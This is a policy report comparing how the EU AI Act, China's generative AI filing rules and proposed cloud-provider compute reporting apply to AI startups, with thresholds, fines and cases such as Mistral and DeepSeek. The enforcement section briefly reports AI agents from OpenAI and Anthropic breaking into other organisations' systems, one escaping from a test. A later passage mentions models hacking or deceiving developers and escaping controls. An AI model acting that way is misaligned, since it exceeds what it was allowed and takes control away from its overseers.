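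The Act applies only once a company puts a model on the EU market, whether for a fee or for free. Research and testing before that point are exempt. Laboratory A, which sells nothing, would have no duties until it released a model in Europe, and could stay outside the Act indefinitely if it kept the model for its own research.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. This definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a threshold for training compute. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than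 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

At the rental prices used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which a startup could afford from its first round of investment. The compute figure is only a guide. A model trained with ten times as much compute purely to transcribe speech would not be general-purpose, because it could do only one thing.

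Providers of models released since 2 August 2025 have had to comply from the start. Those with models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027.

### The presumption of systemic risk

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines expect providers to estimate their compute before a large training run, so a startup would normally notify before it had a model to show anyone. The notification must include the estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

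The provider can argue in the notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A startup that trained inefficiently and ended up with a mediocre model might succeed with this argument. The provider has to make the case, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. California has no comparable exception.

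The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, capabilities, autonomy, ability to use tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A small company that distilled a very capable model for a few thousand dollars would be far below every American compute threshold but could still face the EU's full duties. After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

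The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

### What providers must do

Article 53 gives four duties to every provider of a general-purpose model, including a startup that spent $140,000 on training. Each provider must write technical documentation and show it to regulators on request, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

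Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack. California allows a small frontier developer to release a model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, but doing so would break EU law.

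Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a startup whose model has passed 10^25 training operations can't qualify by publishing the weights.

Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from some obligations. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The Commission's guidelines rule out charging for the model and licences that forbid commercial use or restrict companies with many users. A startup that publishes weights for researchers and sells commercial licences to everyone else, as startups often do, therefore gets no exemption.

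### The Code of Practice

The Act only briefly describes duties such as assessing systemic risk. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission. The code was published in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must find another adequate way to comply and submit it to the Commission for assessment, according to Article 55 as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. A startup would probably find it cheaper to adopt an approach the Commission has already accepted than to design its own, as a large company can afford to do. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement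 powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, and in most cases bring in independent outside evaluators. The incident rules are stricter than those in the American state laws. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. The state laws cover weight theft only if it leads to death or injury.

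### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many startups retrain another company's open model. The American state laws leave it unclear whether these startups must count the original developer's compute. The EU guidelines presume that a company has become the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out how much the original used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. At the prices used earlier, that much compute would cost about $4.7 million and $47,000, respectively.

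A company that modifies a model beyond the limit usually has to document only its changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

Because the limit is a third of the compute used to train the original model, two startups that spend the same amount can have very different duties. A startup that spends $5 million retraining a model that took just over 10^25 operations exceeds the limit and must meet every duty in Article 55. A startup that spends $5 million retraining Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, has no duties as a model provider, because it would have to spend about $18 million to exceed the limit. If xAI published the weights of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, another company could spend over $220 million retraining it and remain below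 the limit. That retraining alone would use enough compute to make the company a frontier developer in California.

The test also misses changes that use little compute but make a model much more capable. DeepSeek made a Llama model far better at reasoning by fine-tuning it on about 800,000 worked solutions. If each solution was 2,000 tokens long, this would have taken roughly 6.7 × 10^20 operations, about a fiftieth of the lower substitute limit.

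The Commission isn't bound by the one-third threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) calls it an "indicative criterion", and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). So in practice, most startups that fine-tune open models have no duties as model providers.

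Startups that only build products on other companies' models have no obligations under the general-purpose model rules, though the Act's rules on AI systems may apply to their products. They also have a right to complain if they think a supplier has broken the rules, and since 31 July 2026 they have been able to do so through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

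### The size classes and what they are worth

The AI Act uses the EU's standard definitions of a small company for certain concessions. The figures for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) come from a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Those for small mid-caps, the next class up, come from a Council of the EU paper.

| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet |
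|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (SME) | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small (SME) | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium (SME) | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

A company must be within the staff limit but needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. A laboratory like A, with billions of dollars in the bank and no sales, counts as an SME if it employs fewer than 250 people. B, whose sales average $40 million a year, could also qualify. D could not, because a subsidiary must add its parent's staff and turnover to its own. A company keeps its SME status until it has exceeded the limits for two years in a row.

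A separate bill would raise the limits for small mid-caps, extending some support measures to companies with up to 1,000 staff and €200 million in turnover, according to MLex's *New 'small mid-cap company' category backed by EU lawmakers in committee* (2026). The full Parliament was due to vote on it in the autumn.

The AI Act gained provisions for small mid-caps through the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The main change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation also gave small mid-caps several concessions that only SMEs had before, which the Commission had estimated would help another 8,250 companies. ACT, a trade group that had called the high-risk rules disproportionate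 for its smaller members, says in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that the changes address several of its concerns.

The omnibus did not change the articles on model providers' duties and fines. Its only change to the model rules themselves is that the Commission can no longer give a code of practice legal force across the EU, though it still assesses whether a code is adequate. Under the omnibus, the AI Office also supervises most products that a company builds on its own model, as well as the model itself, so startups that make both no longer have to deal with national authorities about those products.

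Most of the concessions apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than to the models inside them.

| Concession | Who gets it | Does it lighten duties on models? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower maximum fines | SMEs and, for most offences, small mid-caps | No |
| Shorter technical documentation | SMEs and small mid-caps | No, only for high-risk systems |
| Simplified quality management | SMEs | No, only for high-risk systems |
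| Priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision | SMEs; small mid-caps in the AI Office's own sandbox | No, sandboxes are for AI systems |
| Simplified ways to comply under Recital 109 | SMEs | Yes, but not binding |
| Less detailed model reports under the Code | Signatories that are SMEs or small mid-caps | Yes |
| Help from the AI Office with outside evaluation | Signatories that are SMEs or small mid-caps | Yes |

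Recital 109 is the Act's clearest statement about small model providers. It calls for compliance to take account of a provider's size, and for simplified methods that don't impose an "excessive cost" on SMEs (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 109*). A recital explains a law's purpose and can guide a court, but a startup can't rely on it to avoid a duty in the Act's articles.

The Act also requires the Code's performance indicators and reporting commitments to reflect differences in size. A late 2024 draft of the Code had separate performance indicators for SMEs, according to the artificialintelligenceact.eu guide. The final version dropped performance indicators altogether.

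The final safety chapter lets SMEs and small mid-caps put less detail in their model reports, to the extent that their size and capacity require. They can also ask the AI Office for support when they need outside evaluators, and the preamble allows for excusing them from some reporting. They must still assess their models' risks, so a 40-person laboratory has to do the same kinds of work as Google.

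### Fines fall harder on small providers

The lower maximum fines for SMEs that guides to the Act often mention apply to AI systems, but not to providers of general-purpose models. Fines under Article 99 are normally capped at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for an SME the cap is whichever is lower. This SME rule covers only fines "referred to in this Article", according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, and fines on providers of general-purpose models are in Article 101.

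Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no lower cap for SMEs. The omnibus gave small mid-caps their own lower cap, but that cap also applies only under Article 99.

A startup with €10 million in turnover that makes a model and a chatbot based on it would face different maximum fines for each. If the chatbot fails to tell users that they are talking to a machine, the maximum is 3 percent of turnover, or €300,000. If the startup fails to document the model, the maximum is €15 million, one and a half times its turnover. For a laboratory with no turnover, the SME cap on the chatbot fine would be zero, and the maximum for the model would still be €15 million.

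The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore fixed at €15 million, which is a larger share of a smaller company's sales. By contrast, the American state laws set no civil penalty for frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

The Commission is unlikely to fine a startup the maximum for a paperwork error. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it has to consider how serious the offence was and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also consider commitments made under the Code, which gives a small company another reason to sign. The EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel any fine.

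### Mistral

Mistral is the best-known European startup that these rules cover. In the autumn of 2023, when the company was a few months old and governments and Parliament were negotiating the final text, it lobbied against binding rules for models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products, not the underlying technology. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties on foundation models.

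The final Act kept the binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Mistral soon crossed that threshold. It released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, and the artificialintelligenceact.eu guide lists that model among 15 that Epoch AI estimated to be above it as of February 2025. Mistral had well under 250 employees and little revenue at the time, so it was an SME whose model the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. Its research licence for the model forbade commercial use, so the model wouldn't have qualified as open source.

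In early July 2025, Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch joined dozens of European executives in asking the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. About a week later, Mistral said it would sign the Code of Practice. Signing was compatible with wanting fewer duties, since the Code was probably the cheapest way to meet the ones that applied.

Mistral's later models may be below the threshold. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses about 41 billion for each token. By the formula given earlier, Mistral would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, not counting compute used for reinforcement learning or synthetic data. A more capable model could have lighter duties than the one it replaced, unless the Commission designated it.

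Mistral's latest figures put it above both of the Act's size classes. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and press reports put its annualised revenue above $400 million early in 2026. Those figures are well over both financial limits for a small mid-cap, and over the proposed €200 million turnover limit. The two-year rule may have delayed its formal change of status.

Losing that status changes very little for Mistral's models. The company can no longer send the AI Office a shorter model report or ask for help as a small firm, but its duties and the maximum fine under Article 101 don't depend on size class. The loss matters more for its chat assistant, where Mistral no longer gets the lower cap on fines.

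### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It prefers to hold a technical discussion with the company first, which suits startups that have few lawyers and may not know what the regulator expects.

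If those discussions fail, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the provider's own employees have. The provider can't impose technical limits that interfere with the test. These access rules make no allowance for the company's size. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. A startup that sells only one model could then lose all its income, as it could under the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act bill.

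The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler says that companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned safety, while others concerned copyright and transparency and were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary discussions or hadn't published a training summary. Epoch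 AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had only 12 developers in mid-2025, so some of the requests probably went to companies with smaller models.

The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's agent escaped from a test, and the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. If that exclusion applied, it would also protect a startup whose unreleased model did the same thing.

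On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No one appears to have reported a model recall or a fine on a model provider by early December 2026, so it is still unknown how much the Commission would reduce a fine because the provider was small.

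## China's filing and registration of generative AI services

The Chinese rules that matter most to a startup are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of compute or company size. A company with five employees and a model that cost $10,000 to train has the same basic duty as Alibaba once it opens a chatbot to people there. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the filing system.

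### Which services have to file

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA translation, 2023) apply to anyone, including an individual, who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the mainland public. This includes selling access through a programming interface (API). Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of every public service (Library of Congress, 2023).

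The condition excludes very little. In *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a compliance guide for companies, 崔, 范 and colleagues (2026) warn that it reaches well beyond news and social media, and that giving the public information or interaction can be enough to meet it. They also list mistakes companies make about launch dates, such as assuming that a beta test is exempt even if any member of the public can join it.

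Article 2 of the Measures excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Laboratory A, the hypothetical company with billions of dollars and no sales, would not have to file anything, however large its model. The Measures also exclude Chinese startups that sell only abroad. They do cover foreign services that reach mainland users, and the CAC can have other agencies block those that break the rules.

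*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 Bit Wise article based on interviews with Chinese lawyers, reported that officials sometimes make companies file for products aimed at business customers, which might seem to be outside the system. The Measures don't mention publishing a model's weights, so a startup that did this and ran no service of its own would have a good argument that it had nothing to file. Any company that then built a public chatbot on those weights would have to file.

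### Three procedures

Chinese companies use "filing" in at least two senses, and 崔 and colleagues say that some get into trouble by completing only the easier filing. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out three procedures.

| | Algorithm filing | Full filing of a generative AI service | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical company | Uses algorithms to recommend or generate content | Trained or fine-tuned the model behind its public service | Calls a model that another company has filed, without changing it |
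| Where it applies | The CAC's website | Provincial internet office, then the CAC | Provincial internet office |
| Security assessment report | A self-assessment of the algorithm | Yes | No |
| Officials test the model | No | Yes, at both levels | Yes |

Algorithm filing dates from 2022 rules on recommendation systems, which let a company file up to ten working days after launch. Bit Wise calls this filing largely a formality. Full filing is much harder, and a company must complete it before launch. Article 17 mentions only the security assessment and the algorithm filing, so regulators built the full procedure in practice without writing it into the Measures. One lawyer told Bit Wise that formal law-making may follow.

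Registration, the lighter route, suits the many startups that put their own interface on someone else's model. They still have to submit a keyword list, test questions and a working test account. If they fine-tune the model, the result needs a full filing. The EU's one-third threshold spares most startups that fine-tune, but in China a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning triggers the full filing requirement.

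崔 and colleagues list building on an unfiled foreign open model as a common reason that companies fail to meet their filing duty. They advise startups to choose a base model that has already been filed.

### What the startup has to prepare

A company of 12 people in Beijing that fine-tunes a filed open model to make a homework tutor would need six documents: an application form, a security assessment report, a user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The form covers the model's functions and users, the source and size of its training data, and the computing that will run the service. 崔 and colleagues do not list training compute, a major factor in California and EU rules, among the items.

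The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but filings are assessed against it. The figures below come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| What the company checks | How much | Pass mark |
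|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, read by people | At least 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | 96% clean |
| Filtered training data, scanned by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers to risky questions | At least 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% acceptable |
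| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses no more than 5% |

The limits of 5 percent on data sources and 90 percent on answers are in the standard's main text. The other limits are in an appendix of reference methods, so companies have a little room to argue over them. The company also needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it should update every week, and it should update its question banks every month.

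The last row of the table keeps the company from passing by having its model refuse every question that touches on politics. Such a model would do very well on the questions it should refuse, but it would fail on the questions it should answer, which cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age and health.

Keyword filters don't help a startup reach the 90 percent mark, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing. The startup has to train better behaviour into the model itself. Guangdong province asks for 20 test accounts, ten with the safety filter on and ten with it off.

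The checking would take one employee about 110 hours, or a little under three weeks, assuming a minute to read each of 4,000 training items, two minutes to judge each of 1,000 answers and a minute for each of the 600 refusal questions. Writing the question banks, documenting the rights to the data and retraining a model that fails would probably take far longer. Each source of training data needs a licence, a contract or a collection record, and personal information needs the consent of the people concerned or another legal basis. Meeting these requirements could be the hardest part for a startup that scraped its data quickly from the web.

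### Review by the province and then by the CAC

In Beijing, a startup first phones the city's internet office, which has provincial status. The office emails a short information form and puts the company in a queue. Officials then test the model in person and provide the actual application form only after it passes. Shanghai gives out the application form first. In Guangdong, two or three employees who know the product, algorithms and compliance work attend a preliminary test. Guangdong also asks for 200 blocked keywords on each of 17 risks, although the national standard calls for only 100 on each of the nine that concern discrimination.

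The startup sends its documents and test accounts to the provincial office, which checks the paperwork, runs its own tests and either asks for changes or forwards the file to the CAC. Experts there review the file again, the CAC consults other ministries, including those for industry and public security, and officials test the model a second time. If the model fails at this stage, the startup has to file again. If it passes, the CAC issues a filing number and publishes the service's name. The startup then has to display the model's name and number prominently in its product or on the product's details page.

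Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this registration or licensing. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, reported that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan, another specialist, thought the system was closer to licensing because regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The 2026 guide supports Sheehan's account for full filings, where a company effectively needs permission because it can't launch until two levels of government have tested its model. Zhang's description now fits the algorithm filing better.

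The CAC publishes only successful applications, so people outside government don't know how many fail. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company couldn't really fail, because it could always adjust its model and try again. But for a startup that depends on investors' money, a third or fourth attempt could have much the same effect as a refusal.

### How long it takes and how many have passed

Beijing's internet office said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models by then, the most in the country. The office was reporting on its own performance, but the four-month figure is consistent with ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, which puts the usual review at two to five months. That article, about the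 agents who prepare filings for a fee, also says that a rejected application can extend the process to a year.

崔 and colleagues allow about five months before submission: one for preparing data, two for training and two for tuning and internal tests. With a two-month review, the Beijing startup would launch about seven months after it began. It would have needed much of that time to build the tutor anyway, so the filing adds only the review and any extra tuning needed to pass the tests.

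By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 products had registered, according to the latest official count, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

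| Added in September and October | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full filings | 73 | 133 |
| Registrations | 35 | 224 |

The algorithm registry is larger still, with 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*. A law that binds thousands of companies is plainly not aimed at frontier developers. However, the Chinese government, unlike California's, has a list of the companies it regulates.

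### What startup laboratories have experienced

The CAC cleared its first group of chatbots on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Measures took effect. Officials had probably started reviewing the models some time before the rules were in force. The group included two startups, Zhipu and MiniMax, along with large companies such as Baidu. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, an article for a firm that helps foreign apps enter China, lists both startups among the 117 services on the first consolidated list, along with Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot. DeepSeek has also filed.

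None of the four appears to have published how many people worked on its filing or what it cost. As a rough guide to the work, one filing agent told ChinaTalk's reporter that it needed 15 working days to write the documents, expected about four months of review and would refund the whole fee if the CAC rejected the model. Agents earn more when companies are worried, but the refund offer suggests that most of their clients are approved.

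Local governments also pay companies that complete the process. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, reimburses evaluation and related costs up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Beijing's economic development zone gives a flat 1 million yuan, and Shanghai's Xuhui district offers a single company up to 5 million yuan in total for filings and registrations. These sums are industrial policy, not estimates of what a filing costs, but a startup in the right district could receive more than it spends, which no American or European frontier law offers.

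DeepSeek's record shows how lightly the system regulates a company after its first filing. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found that the registries track families of models, so the V3 model and the far better reasoning model R1 share one "DeepSeek" entry, and the company could release R1 without a second public filing. Officials may have reviewed R1 privately, since Bit Wise's interviewees described continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch.

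DeepSeek and MiniMax also helped draft the national standard, along with two other startups, 01.AI and ModelBest, and units of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Small companies therefore helped set the tests they take, though nobody has shown what they changed.

Claims that filing has held startups back are mostly inference. Bit Wise suggested that companies might turn to business customers or launch abroad first while they waited. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that only about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had been filed, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer a public service. The big startup laboratories have kept growing under the system. Zhipu sold new shares worth about HK$31.4 billion, or roughly $4 billion, in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

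### Enforcement and the newer rules

The Measures set no fine of their own. Article 21 refers to penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and otherwise lets officials issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Enforcement through app stores has been faster. 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that one leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect.

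Enforcement in 2025 mostly gave companies a chance to comply. Officials in Jiangsu found 50 websites and 42 apps that had not filed or registered, and gave them a deadline to do so. Shanghai opened its first penalty cases under the Measures against three websites that had turned their AI features back on after officials ordered them to turn the features off. The campaigns then grew, and in the first stage of one in 2026, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree.

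Regulators have also extended the system to new kinds of product. Since 1 September 2025, a compulsory standard has set out how companies must label AI-generated content, both visibly and in a file's metadata. The safety standard that followed in November requires models that run on a phone or other device to have their own keyword checks and keep safety logs. The CAC announced the first seven filings for phone-based services in July 2026 and added three more in September and October.

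In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued interim measures on AI companions, meaning services that imitate a person in conversation. The measures took effect in July. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), providers must manage security from a service's launch to its closure and may not pass users' conversations to third parties. Only one such service completed a filing in September and October. These additions all depend on what a product does for its users, so none exempts a small company.

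### Content tests and catastrophic risk

The national standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* described the 2024 draft as focusing mainly on content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and the final list has the same emphasis.

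The list does not name chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks by the model, or loss of control. Officials could fail a model under the terrorism or national security headings for explaining how to make a nerve agent. But they have no stated test for whether a model can hack a network on its own or deceive its developer, the abilities that the American definitions of catastrophic risk single out.

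Because the pass marks are averages, a model can pass while failing every question on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 badly and everything else well would score 97.5 percent, above the pass mark of 90. The bank of questions to refuse needs only 20 on terrorism out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that refused none of those 12 but all the others would score 96 percent, which is also a pass. Officials running their own tests would probably notice, but the company could truthfully report that it had met the standard.

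China requires even a startup with a very small model to let officials test it before public release, which the American state laws do not. If the CAC decided to add questions on weapons or hacking, it would already have the test accounts, the testers and the power to delay a release. An American state would have to set up all of these.

Updates would remain a weak point even then. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings but only one change to an existing entry, although more than 1,100 services were already on the list and many of them must have changed models in that time. The standard requires companies to have a system for reassessing safety themselves after an important update, and 崔 and colleagues warn that hiding a major change can count as a false filing. But a startup could file a weak model, replace it a year later with one that is far better at hacking,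 and keep showing the public the same filing number. CSET's editors question whether the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

The Measures also require providers to report illegal content and illegal use, but not a model that escapes its developer's controls. The committee behind the national standard discusses loss of control and weapons in its September 2025 *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, but the framework is guidance, and the filing form has no section on either subject. China's planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a general AI law, which could add duties on these subjects. The law does not appear to have passed by early December.

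## Regulation through cloud providers and access to computing power

Unlike China, which keeps a register of AI services, no American state keeps a register of small frontier developers. Cloud providers already hold much of the information such a register would need, because most startups rent their chips from them.

For most startups that want to train a large model, renting chips is the only realistic option. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 25,000 H100s would cost $625 million, not including the building and electricity. Renting them for long enough to reach 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. The main providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with specialists such as CoreWeave that rent out little except AI chips.

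In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers, modelled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and others, gave the providers a wider role, which *Beyond Training* summarises as securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Both proposals fitted policy at the time, because Executive Order 14110 was in force and the Commerce Department was writing rules for cloud providers. Since President Trump revoked the order, proposals have often concerned export controls instead.

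### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long, because it needs this information for billing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers use allocation logs, billing records and usage data to calculate how many operations each customer has performed. A startup can do the same calculation from its own cloud bill.

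A cloud provider can't tell from chip-hours alone whether a customer is training a model. A company that ran a chatbot on 8,000 H100s for a year would use about 70 million chip-hours, as many as a training run of 10^26 operations. The provider can usually distinguish the two by how the chips are used. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and they need a very fast network because they constantly exchange results. A chatbot's chips work in small groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. Software can classify workloads from these patterns, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says it becomes less accurate when a job is split among providers.

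None of this tells the provider what the model can do, such as whether it is any good at biology.

### From sign-up to report

The San Francisco laboratory in the earlier example wants to rent 25,000 H100s from 1 February 2027. Under a know-your-customer rule, it would deal with its cloud provider before dealing with any regulator. At sign-up it would give its legal identity, its ultimate owners, its key staff and the purpose of the work. The provider would check these details, much as a bank does when a company opens an account.

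Once training began, the provider would keep a running total of chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest that the provider issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, which it could do without looking at the customer's data or code. If the warnings came at 10 and 50 percent of 10^26 operations, the laboratory would trigger the first around 12 February and the second around 31 March, and would pass the threshold around 28 May.

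Those dates assume that the provider knows the chips are running at 40 percent of peak speed. If it assumed peak speed instead, it would conclude around 19 March that the laboratory had passed the threshold, when the true total was only about 4 × 10^25. A rule would have to specify which figure to use, or let the customer correct the estimate.

The cloud provider would then report to the government. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes reports twice a year, which would suit an audit of export controls but would be too slow to give warning of a training run. If a laboratory finished training on 20 June, a report covering January to June would arrive after the model existed. To give early warning, the provider would need to report as soon as a customer's use of computing power passed a set level.

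Some proposals would require providers to do more than report. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues that governments should be able to halt AI development, would require providers to refuse computing power above the threshold to any customer they hadn't verified. Governments could also require a licence. This would be a much bigger change for a startup than filling in a form, because the startup would need permission to begin.

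### Attempts so far

No government in the United States requires cloud providers to report a domestic startup's training runs. The measures that came closest either failed or concern foreign customers.

| Measure | Whom providers would check or report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal (January 2024) | Foreign customers of US cloud providers | No final rule appears to have followed |
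| California SB 1047 (2024) | Any customer using enough computing to train a covered model | Never law; the governor vetoed it |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access (November 2026) | Customers of data centres abroad, to find those based in or owned from China and other restricted countries | In force since 19 November; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Lawler's bill on remote access (2025) | None directly; extends export controls to cloud access | Bill; passed the House |
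| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Foreign adversaries suspected of misuse, by voluntary report | Bill |

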